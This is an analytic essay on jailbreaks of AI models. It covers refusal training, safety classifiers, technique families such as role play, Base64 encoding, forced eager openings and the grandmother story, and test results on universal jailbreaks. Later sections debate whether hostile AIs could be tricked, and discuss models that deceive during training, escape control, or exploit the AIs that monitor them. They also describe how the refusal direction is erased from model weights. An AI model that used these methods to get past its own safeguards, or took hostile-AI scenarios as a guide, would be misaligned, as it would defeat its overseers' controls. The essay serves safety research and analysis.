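# What persistent jailbreaks show about manipulating an AI system's own goals

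## What a jailbreak is, and how well jailbreaks work in 2026

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Users have been finding jailbreaks, and companies patching them, for about as long as chatbots have been public. The patches have helped, though unevenly. In July 2026 testers could still unlock two of four leading models in bulk, using techniques that circulate on public forums. Some people infer from this persistence that if users can talk a model out of its rules, perhaps they could also talk a hostile AI out of its plans. A hostile AI here means a system whose own goals conflict with people's and which plans to achieve them against resistance. How far jailbreaks support that idea depends on which part of a system they act on, which in turn depends on how developers build the model and what they put around it.

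### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to predict text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After a vast number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any kind of text. The procedure itself treats a recipe for a nerve agent the same way as a recipe for a cake. Developers do filter the training data, but much of the chemistry, biology and computer security that an attacker would want is also material that students need.

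In a second stage, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They train it on example conversations in which an assistant answers well, then let it produce its own answers, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns to play a character, or persona, in this case a helpful assistant. Refusal behaviour, the trained tendency to decline certain requests, comes from the same stage. Some of the training requests ask for dangerous things, and the high-scoring answers are the ones that decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, for biology, the company built synthetic examples from threat scenarios and added more of them near the boundary where earlier models had refused too much or too little.

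This kind of training leaves gaps. OpenAI tested its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol on held-out requests in the most severe biology category, with no other protection running, and judged 94.3 per cent of the responses safe, so about one in eighteen was not. The knowledge the model gained in the first stage also stays in its weights, and the training only makes the model tend not to give it out.

Developers therefore add separate filters. A safeguard layer is any measure against harmful output, whether refusal training inside the model or a filter around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's filters, which it calls classifiers, as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and block the main model from responding when a request or an answer looks dangerous. OpenAI runs several classifiers in sequence. One monitors GPT-5.6 Sol's activations, the numbers the model computes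 as it runs. If it detects that harmful content is likely, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check clears it. A fast classifier also sorts conversations by topic and passes suspicious ones to a second language model, which compares the response with a list of threats. On a deliberately difficult test set, this arrangement caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases.

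Filters also block harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests it expected to be harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. That decision became important in June 2026, when a dispute broke out over what counts as a jailbreak.

### The main kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks belong to one of a few families. In role play, the attacker targets the persona that would normally decline by asking the model to answer as another character. In disguise, the attacker puts the request into a code, another language or a picture of text, which refusal training may have covered thinly or a filter may be unable to read. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves in small steps, so that each new request is close to something the model has already answered. In persuasion, the attacker gives the model reasons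 to comply, such as a false claim of authority. Optimised strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a computer search has found to make a compliant answer more likely.

Attackers mix these freely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a technical report for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, breaks the common techniques down into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, and the rest reframe it, re-encode it or follow up on the model's first reply. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team rewrote published techniques instead of copying them, because companies patch the exact wording of well-known prompts but the underlying mechanism often still works.

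Researchers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity, than about a single embarrassing answer, which is of little use to a serious attacker. Each study sets its own threshold for "most". In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies means attacks that take a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. FAR.AI counts successes on a fixed list of requests. These differences make totals from different teams hard to compare.

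### FAR.AI's test of July 2026

FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies against the same 1,500 attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 of them by combining building blocks at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) specified the other 500 by hand. They tried every attack on each model in five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the 72 harmful requests in at least one domain. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful purpose, and the other half asked for technical content with hardly any innocent use.

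The team screened the attacks on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and kept only those that worked at least half the time, because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Automated graders counted an answer as a success if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the specific harmful content.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
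|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, more than three quarters of the red-teamer's 500 attacks were universal in at least one domain, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model. These attacks tended to succeed on the same models and in the same domains as the random ones. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.93. Expertise mostly made attacks more effective against weaknesses that random search had already found. However, none of the red-teamer's attacks was universal in biology on Grok 4.5, even though it was one of the weaker models.

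The counts are probably too low. People labelled 600 of the responses by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes, while wrongly counting 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on nine requests in ten would have scored about 69 per cent and failed to qualify. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the test measured whether safeguards failed, not how much a terrorist would have gained from the answers. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for ranking the models but are not market prices.

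Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two better models to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but their test could not isolate the cause. They sent their attacks through each company's ordinary API, which tested the model and filters together, so when an attack failed, they could not tell from the outcome alone which layer had stopped it.

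### Why an empty search proves little

OpenAI's system card, which appeared a few days before FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reports a very different result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs after each. By OpenAI's account, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, which are programs that use them. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's skill intact.

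The two results are compatible because the testers did different things. The institute could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy that model enforced, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, which ordinary attackers cannot do. A tester with that feedback can adjust an attack until it passes. FAR.AI left out all methods that adapt to the target's responses because they cost too much to run across thousands of attacks. Timm and colleagues note, however, that these methods do best against the well-defended models on which fixed attacks stall. FAR.AI also tested later, and by launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, though the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

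The sample size also limits what a clean result can show. If a fraction *p* of all possible combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random draws all miss is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 0.3 per cent. The pool held more than 100 million combinations, so finding nothing in 1,000 tries is consistent with about 300,000 working attacks of the same simple kind, in addition to any of the kinds that the pool excluded. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a clean result as a certificate of safety.

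FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute found one for malicious cyber requests. Computer Weekly, covering an earlier report, wrote that the institute had found ways to bypass every system it tested, although the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours. OpenAI thinks any model is likely to have some universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks in general. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For the best-defended products, the realistic question is how much effort, skill and inside knowledge a jailbreak takes.

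### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. Three days later the US government put both models under export controls. The order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

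The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic did not deny that this got past its safeguards, but argued that it hardly mattered, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The request fell into a category of probably harmless work that the classifiers blocked out of caution. Anthropic called such cases minor jailbreaks and distinguished them from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

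During the dispute over the Amazon report, someone posting as Pliny also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique did not amount to defeating the model's safety systems, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The Amazon technique was a jailbreak in the plain sense of an input that gets a model to do what its developers configured it to refuse. Anthropic effectively conceded this by using the word "minor", so the dispute over that technique was about severity. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and almost all the public information about the Amazon report comes from the company, so its account deserves some caution. Outside testers face the same difficulty more widely. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but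 dispute their severity and decide alone how quickly to act.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the draft, assessors give a jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

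- capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond what existing tools already offer;
- capability scope: how many unrelated kinds of attack the same technique unlocks;
- ease of deployment: how little skill and human steering it needs;
- ease of discovery: how easily someone else could find it.

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it limits how much the other scores can change the rating. The baseline rises as ordinary tools improve, so a technique that scores two today could score zero later. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain. The design closely resembles a scheme Anthropic had drafted with its partners that summer. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on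 it before then.

### Model or filter

The Forum's four scores don't show which safeguard layer failed, and that is the detail most relevant to the question of a hostile AI. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* pointed out that getting a model to drop a refusal in conversation is different from defeating an external classifier.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking systems switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. With the blocking systems on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded on none. The jailbreak had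 not impaired the model's ability to do the tasks, and most of the protection came from software outside the model.

A jailbreak can also succeed without changing the model's willingness to help. OpenAI uses its monitors to block some dual-use work that it doesn't train the model to refuse, such as large-scale automated hunting for vulnerabilities by users it has not vetted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that closed the gap Amazon's researchers had found. When a company relies on a filter like these, a user who gets a request past it has bypassed a separate program, and the model may simply have answered a question it was never trained to decline.

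## The argument from jailbreaks to a hostile AI that people could manipulate

A user who gets a request past a filter has learned little about the model behind it. An argument about hostile AI therefore has to start from the cases in which the model itself gives way, and then get from a refusal to a goal. Written out in full, it runs:

1. People reliably get AI systems to act against what training instilled in them.
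2. What they override is relevantly like the goals a hostile AI would have, or overriding it gives access to those goals.
3. The weakness would survive greater capability, and it would survive in an AI that expects attack.

So people could steer or trick a hostile AI.

Premise 1 has the most evidence, though "reliably" needs qualifying because the best-defended models withstood the public techniques that jailbroke rival models in bulk. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) suggests that jailbreaks persist because developers patch the mechanism of each known attack but leave many similar ones open, as in the long contest between attackers and defenders in computer security. That explanation fits the UK AI Security Institute's experience with GPT-5.6, which it jailbroke again after each round of repairs.

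Researchers test premise 2 by measuring what changes inside a model during a jailbreak and by checking whether a jailbroken model starts to pursue anything the attacker didn't ask for. Other evidence comes from experiments on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) in which the attacker targets the agent's objective rather than its refusals. To test premise 3, researchers can run the same attacks on weaker and stronger models, and feed false information to a system that has reason to suspect a test.

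### Refusals, beliefs and goals

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers and refuses to give an outsider the administrator password. If none of its goals depend on keeping the password secret, and it refuses only because training taught it to, then a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal is enough. The outsider could also persuade the agent that he is the new administrator. This is belief manipulation, which means giving a system false information so that it acts differently while its goals stay the same. The agent still aims to protect the servers and believes it is doing so. The outsider changes that goal only if he makes the agent stop aiming to protect the servers, so that it would give the password to someone it knew was an intruder.

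These cases may look identical when the password appears on the screen, but the agent's later behavior differs. A deceived agent that learns the truth will try to lock the intruder out, whereas an agent whose goal has changed has no reason to. If the jailbreak only stopped the agent from refusing, the agent will probably refuse again in the next conversation, once the jailbreak is no longer in its context.

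The argument can also easily confuse two kinds of goal. An assigned goal is an objective that someone gives a system in its instructions, such as "maximise the fund's profit". A system's own goal is an outcome it pursues across situations because of what it learned, whoever is instructing it. A hostile AI has goals of its own by definition. If an experimenter talks an agent out of maximising the fund's profit, the agent may only have done what it learned to do, which is to follow the most recent instructions it finds credible. The result would support premise 2 only if an agent could be talked out of its own goals in the same way.

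The conclusion that people could "steer or trick" a hostile AI therefore needs two kinds of support. Steering it requires some influence over its goals, but people could trick it by influencing only its beliefs, even if nobody could change its goals.

### Jailbreaks as a way of controlling AI

In late 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent in an essay called "AI is easy to control". They thought it made no sense to cite jailbreaks as a sign that AI is hard to control, as some people had, because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". The researcher Sam Marks quotes this line in a comment under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

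Pope argues at greater length that people control the model throughout, though different people do so at different times. A developer trains a model to behave in one way, and a user who wants something else writes a prompt. The model typically behaves in line with whichever method someone applied last. Pope likens the conclusion that AI has a built-in resistance to control to deciding, after watching table tennis, that the ball has a built-in tendency to turn round when struck.

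He also thinks prompts work better on AIs than persuasion does on people. Whoever writes the prompt controls everything the AI perceives and can try many versions without the AI knowing about the earlier ones. They can often use the model's internals to find the most convincing wording, and they face no consequences for lying to it.

The claim about the last method applied describes the chatbots of 2023 better than the best-defended products of 2026. OpenAI's monitors now inspect GPT-5.6's answer after the user's prompt has affected it, so in that sense the developer often acts last. Pope's list of advantages holds up better, but most of those advantages come from the attacker's position. FAR.AI could send 1,500 attacks to the same unchanged model, which had no memory of earlier attacks to help it resist later ones. People might have that advantage over a hostile AI they held captive, but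 not over one that had copied itself to computers they didn't control.

Marks didn't see Pope and Belrose's point. A developer wants a model never to say racist things, whatever anyone types, but a little pressure from a user is enough to make it say them. Marks takes this to mean that the developer failed at alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what one intends, even though the attacker succeeded. He attributes part of the failure to drives left over from the first stage of training, such as a drive to produce plausible web text, and considers removing them part of alignment. A commenter, Noosphere89, replied that a human, not the AI itself, has to carry out the jailbreak, so the examples show people keeping control.

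The two sides largely agree on the facts and differ over whose control counts. Pope's table-tennis analogy omits a hostile AI's preferences about the outcome, since the ball has no preference about where it lands. Noosphere89's answer also depends on the AI having no such preferences, because an agent with a lasting goal of its own could have a reason to look for ways around its developers' restrictions.

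Marks's leftover drives are a further problem for premise 2. Developers have found it easy to add refusals but hard to make them hold against what the model learned earlier. A hostile AI's goals might be fragile too if they resembled the refusals, but if they resembled the leftover drives, the long history of jailbreaks would be evidence that they are hard to change.

### Jailbreaks as failed goal learning

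*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) agrees with Marks and goes further. Inner misalignment means that a system has learned to pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it for, although the two coincide during training. The essay considers only blatant requests, such as those for nerve agent recipes. Developers never rewarded a model for supplying one, so the training signal was correct, and they had strong commercial reasons to make refusals reliable. The model was also trained on enough internet text to recognize that such help is wrong, and apparently it still can while jailbroken.

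Yet simple tricks, such as changing the language or file format, keep working. Anyone who understood the rule against helping people cause serious harm would recognise a nerve agent recipe in any language. The essay concludes that models may well understand the rule but learned to act on narrow proxies, patterns that produce the right refusals on the training examples and fail elsewhere. It disputes "alignment by default", the view that capable models will come to share human values because their training data is full of them. If that were true, the essay argues, this rule should have been among the easiest to teach, because it is simple, common in the data and heavily reinforced.

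Mikhail Samin, another critic of Pope and Belrose, had replied in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that people worried about extinction from AI don't argue from jailbreaks. By 2026 at least one essay did. But its argument is about how a hostile AI might arise, and gives little help to someone hoping to manipulate one. If the model never adopted the rule as a goal, the jailbreak exposed the lack of a goal rather than overriding one. An advocate of premise 2 would still have to identify a goal that a system did adopt and show it being overridden.

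Some of the essay's readers defended the models. One pointed out that many jailbreaks tell the assistant a story in which helping would be the right thing to do. In a familiar example, the user claims that their late grandmother used to sing a recipe for napalm as a lullaby. If that were true, the user would already know the recipe, and hearing it again would do no harm. The assistant has judged reasonably given what it believes, and in the reader's words, "it's just been conned". Another reader brought up *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a gifted boy destroys an alien planet because adults told him the attack was a simulation.

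A third participant answered that jailbreaks don't generally work by making a model believe something false. Some are strings of apparent gibberish, which give the model no reason to believe or do anything. And people call someone unethical, not deceived, if he lets himself be talked into a murder he knows is wrong.

Both sorts of jailbreak clearly exist, but nobody in the exchange had figures on how common each is. A story about a grandmother manipulates the model's beliefs, so its success lends some support to the idea that people could trick a hostile AI. The success of a disguised request or a meaningless string doesn't support that idea, because neither gives the model a false reason to comply. Even the stories may work partly for other reasons. The reader who described the conned assistant added that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective, which would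 be odd if the plot alone persuaded the model.

### Only a safeguard

A more modest reading is that jailbreaks only defeat a safeguard. Developers add refusals late in training, so getting past them may reveal little about what the rest of the system is trying to do. OpenAI's finding that a jailbroken GPT-5.6 kept its skill at cybersecurity tasks is consistent with this reading.

Models that anyone can download and modify provide a cruder demonstration. The New York Times' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes Heretic, a method for removing such a model's guardrails with very little effort, in effect reversing months of training. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that this was very complicated a year earlier and that people can now do it from a phone. Schwartz has a commercial interest in AI security, and Heretic alters the model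 itself, so it isn't an input-based jailbreak. Still, if people can remove refusals this easily, the refusals probably aren't deeply embedded in the model.

If this reading is right, premise 2 is false. A hostile AI would resist surrender because surrender would defeat its plans, whether or not any developer had trained it to decline. If its refusals were removed, it might still be hostile and would also answer questions about nerve agents.

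A toy calculation illustrates the difference, using invented numbers that nobody has measured in a real system. Suppose a system adds up how much it values an act, subtracts any learned penalty for doing something it should refuse, and acts if the total is above zero.

| System and situation | Value of the act | Refusal penalty | Total | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant facing a harmful request | +3 | 5 | −2 | refuses |
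| The same assistant, jailbroken | +3 | 1 | +2 | complies |
| Hostile AI, told to surrender its access | −10 | 0 | −10 | keeps its access |
| The same AI, 60 per cent sure that surrender serves its goal | +2 | 0 | +2 | surrenders |

The assistant values helping at +3 and refuses only because of the penalty of 5. A jailbreak that cuts the penalty to 1 makes it comply. The hostile AI has no refusal penalty on surrendering its access, so the same kind of jailbreak has no such penalty to reduce.

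Someone could still persuade the AI to surrender its access by lying to it. Suppose the lie makes the AI believe that surrender is worth +10 to it with probability *p* and −10 with probability 1 − *p*. The expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.5. The AI then gives up its access in pursuit of the same goal as before. Changing the goal would mean changing the −10 itself, so that the AI would value surrender even if it understood the consequences correctly.

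Real models may not divide this neatly. A hostile language model would probably also have been trained as an assistant, and might keep a habit of doing what it is told. In the table, this habit would be a bonus for complying, and a jailbreak that raised the bonus above 10 would make the model surrender without lying to it or changing its goals. Some people also hold that goals belong to the personas a model plays, in which case switching persona could change the whole row of numbers at once.

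How clearly beliefs differ from goals is also disputed. Byrnes argues that brains keep expectations and desires separate, but that in a language model there is no clear difference between expecting the next word to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". Belrose doubts that the two are clearly separate even in people.

### An AI that expects the attack

A real hostile AI could be harder to fool than the toy one, whose possible gain equals its possible loss. If the AI would instead lose 90 if the offer were a trick and gain only 10 if it were genuine, it would surrender only if *p* exceeded 0.9. It would also need strong evidence if it started out suspicious. If it initially thought such an offer had a 1 per cent chance of being genuine, raising that even above 50 per cent would take evidence more than 99 times as likely to appear with a genuine offer as with a trick. A bare assurance wouldn't provide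 that evidence, because a liar would give it too.

Samin defends roughly this position but gives no numbers. He says that if an AI is smart enough, already wants something different enough from what people want, and has a cognitive architecture nobody understands, people won't be able to trick it into believing that its simulated environment is the real world, where it can finally take over. He offers no experiment, and his claim is about systems that could kill everyone on the planet or solve alignment outright. A less capable hostile AI could fall well short of his conditions.

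Samin is just as doubtful about steering. He argues that an agent that understands it must score well in training to get what it wants will score well whatever its goal is, even if the goal has nothing to do with humanity. Training then improves its scores without changing the goal. Pope and Belrose expect training to change the parts of the model that produce secret plotting into something that improves the score directly. If Samin is right, steering by prompt looks hopeless, because even training, which changes the model's weights, doesn't change the goal, and a prompt doesn't change the weights at all. If Pope and Belrose are right, developers could remove a hostile goal in training, but that wouldn't show that a user could do it in conversation.

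Byrnes has a different worry, that future AI may not be a language model. He expects something closer to a brain, trained mainly by trial and error, with one part choosing actions and another learning to judge them. Such a system could reach new ideas just by thinking, so controlling what it perceives would give people less control over what it does. A tester can reset a language model and try again because its weights stay fixed while it works. The brain-like system would keep learning as it worked, so an experiment run yesterday would have tested a slightly different system from the one running today. Byrnes also notes that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it and without the brain necessarily erasing it.

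Belrose replied that developers could let the system learn during their experiments and see what happens. They could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. These methods help, but only people who still control the system can use them. Byrnes concedes that many of the essay's optimistic claims seem plausible for AI trained like today's language models, though he finds some pessimistic claims plausible too.

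The best evidence for premise 3 in this debate is an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Gleave's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes how he and his colleagues trained a program that won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. They chose Go because they expected a program built to withstand opponents to be unusually hard to beat. The attack also worked when KataGo searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

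KataGo was still playing to win, and it lost because it misjudged positions. The result is therefore a much better precedent for tricking a hostile AI than for changing its goals. It also dates from 2022 and concerns a narrow program that couldn't consider whether someone was setting a trap.

Gleave concluded that great skill doesn't make an AI system robust. He gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrives (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy), 45 per cent that they would solve it afterwards and 35 per cent that they never would. He counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These are one researcher's guesses from early 2023, but his reason for the 45 per cent is relevant to a hostile AI. He thought that once much of the world's output depended on vulnerable AI, far more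 money would go into protecting it, and AI systems could do part of the research themselves. Attackers would also benefit from automated research, but he thought defenders might gain the advantage, as they eventually did in cryptography.

A weakness can also exist without being useful to an attacker. One reader of the 2026 essay on inner misalignment cited a mathematical paper as proof that, for almost any behaviour a model is capable of, some prompt can make that behaviour nearly certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another reader pointed out that every password system has an input that opens it, the password. Defenders only need to make that input impractical to find.

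A reader of Gleave's essay suggested that people could use such weaknesses deliberately. An AI might find it hard to keep secrets from people who can question it freely, so investigators could try to jailbreak it into admitting that it had broken into a server. The reader also wondered, less seriously, about fighting robot armies with images designed to confuse their vision. Developers might also make their systems robust in general but leave a few secret gaps.

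The essay's author agreed that weaknesses in the main system could be desirable, but warned that criminals or other hostile AIs could exploit them too. He expected transformative AI to make itself robust if a practical fix exists. There might therefore be only a short period in which a system is dangerous and deceptive enough to be worth attacking this way, but not yet capable enough to have fixed its weaknesses. He still saw some value in the method as an early warning.

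That forecast assumes a fix exists, but Gleave's odds implied a 35 per cent chance that nobody would ever find one. People would not necessarily benefit if AI systems stayed vulnerable. Many plans for keeping a powerful AI in check rely on other AI systems to train or inspect it, and Gleave's main concern was that the powerful system would exploit weaknesses in the others. The reader who had suggested using such attacks as a weapon also thought that solving robustness would do more good than harm. The reader noted that the most important uses of these attacks would come after AIs had begun to retrain themselves without anyone's consent.

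## What a jailbreak changes inside a language model

If jailbreaks only defeat a safeguard, refusal should weaken inside a jailbroken model while nearly everything else stays the same. Researchers can check for this in models with public weights by recording the activations while a jailbreak works. However, the first systematic explanation of jailbreaks came from people who could only send prompts and read the replies.

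### Two ways safety training fails

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried 30 jailbreak methods on three leading chatbots of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They proposed that successful jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can make them conflict. In one attack, researchers told the model to begin its answer with an eager phrase. The model writes the phrase because developers penalise refusals of harmless instructions, and a refusal is then very unlikely to follow. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests this way. It answered 2 when the researchers replaced the eager phrase with "Hello!", and 1 with no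 attack. In another attack, they forbade the usual wording of refusals and GPT-4 answered 8 requests. It answered none when they encouraged that wording.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand inputs that its safety training didn't cover. This happens because the model first learns from a huge range of text, while safety training uses far fewer and more ordinary examples. GPT-4 had learned Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and it answered about a third of the harmful requests when both request and answer were in that code. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests. The strongest attacks used both weaknesses at once, and one combination worked on 30 of the 32 requests.

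These measurements are out of date, since the best-defended models of 2026 withstand most fixed public techniques. The explanation has lasted better, because FAR.AI's building blocks for jailbreaks still mostly reframe or re-encode a request. However, Wei and colleagues could confirm the explanation only indirectly, because they couldn't see how the companies had trained the models or what happened inside them. Their comparisons do show that the exact instruction matters.

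Whether a jailbreak would work on a hostile AI depends partly on which weakness it exploits. A jailbreak based on competing objectives exploits the model's trained tendency to comply, the "bonus for complying" in the toy calculation above. Telling a system to begin its answer eagerly achieves nothing if the system has no tendency to follow instructions. A hostile AI that developers trained from scratch to win at something might lack that tendency entirely, whereas one developed from an assistant might keep it, along with the habit of continuing text in the style in which it began. This kind of jailbreak is therefore some evidence about hostile AIs developed from assistants, but hardly any about those trained from scratch to win.

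Gaps in coverage could in principle affect goals too. If a system learned its goal from a narrow set of situations, unfamiliar inputs might not activate that goal. But Wei and colleagues trace the gap to safety training being much narrower than the training before it. A goal formed over long and varied training would probably have fewer such gaps, and someone who found one would learn only where the goal is inactive, without being able to choose a different goal.

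### The refusal direction

To see what a jailbreak does inside a model, researchers need a way to identify refusal in the model's activations. A model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, it has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where prompts that the model handles alike tend to be near each other.

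Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged their internal activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction along which the two groups differ.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with harmful prompts averaging (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which is 5 units long. A new prompt at (4, 7) contains (4×3 + 7×4)/5 = 8 units of it. Erasing the direction subtracts those 8 units and keeps only the part at right angles to it, which moves the point to (−0.8, 0.6). Adding the direction to a typical harmless prompt moves it from (2, 2) to (5, 6), the average for harmful prompts.

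The team calculated such a direction for every layer and several tokens at the end of the prompt. It then kept the one that best turned refusal off when erased and on when added, while changing little else. This worked in all 13 open chat models tested, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Erasing the direction cut the share of harmful requests that Meta's Llama 3 8B refused from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

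Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the model's weights. This cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, two years before the Times reported that people could strip a model's guardrails from a phone. The rest of the model changed surprisingly little. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before. Scores fell on a test of truthfulness, which includes questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories that are close to what models refuse. In a few informal trials, an edited Llama 3 8B gave almost the same answers to harmless requests as the original. When asked which requests on a list it would reject, it also picked the same ones as the original, including instructions for a petrol bomb, but its reasons no longer made sense.

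The researchers also examined an actual jailbreak, though only a single optimised string in one very small model, Qwen 1.8B. When they appended the string to harmful requests, activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the same level as with harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw information from the harmful instruction, but with the string appended they drew it from the string instead. So in this case the jailbreak did act on refusal, by keeping information about the request from reaching the place where the model forms a refusal.

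Other evidence also suggests that the direction doesn't fully explain refusal. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests when run without its default safety instructions, but only 22.6 per cent with them. It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could be something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They found that the same direction is already active on harmful prompts in models that have only learned to predict text and don't refuse anything. It can't represent a decision to refuse in those models, so safety training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

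### Separating harm from refusal

Models refuse most harmful requests, so averaging the two groups can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases where only one of these is present. Models sometimes accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, a term from financial trading.

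The team studied three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, at two points in the prompt. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, and the second came slightly later, among the markers that chat software adds to show that the user has finished and the assistant should reply. The model has read the whole request by either point, but all three models refused harmful instructions less often when the markers were removed. Llama 3's refusals fell from 96 to 58.9 per cent, and those of the other two models fell to between 81 and 85 per cent.

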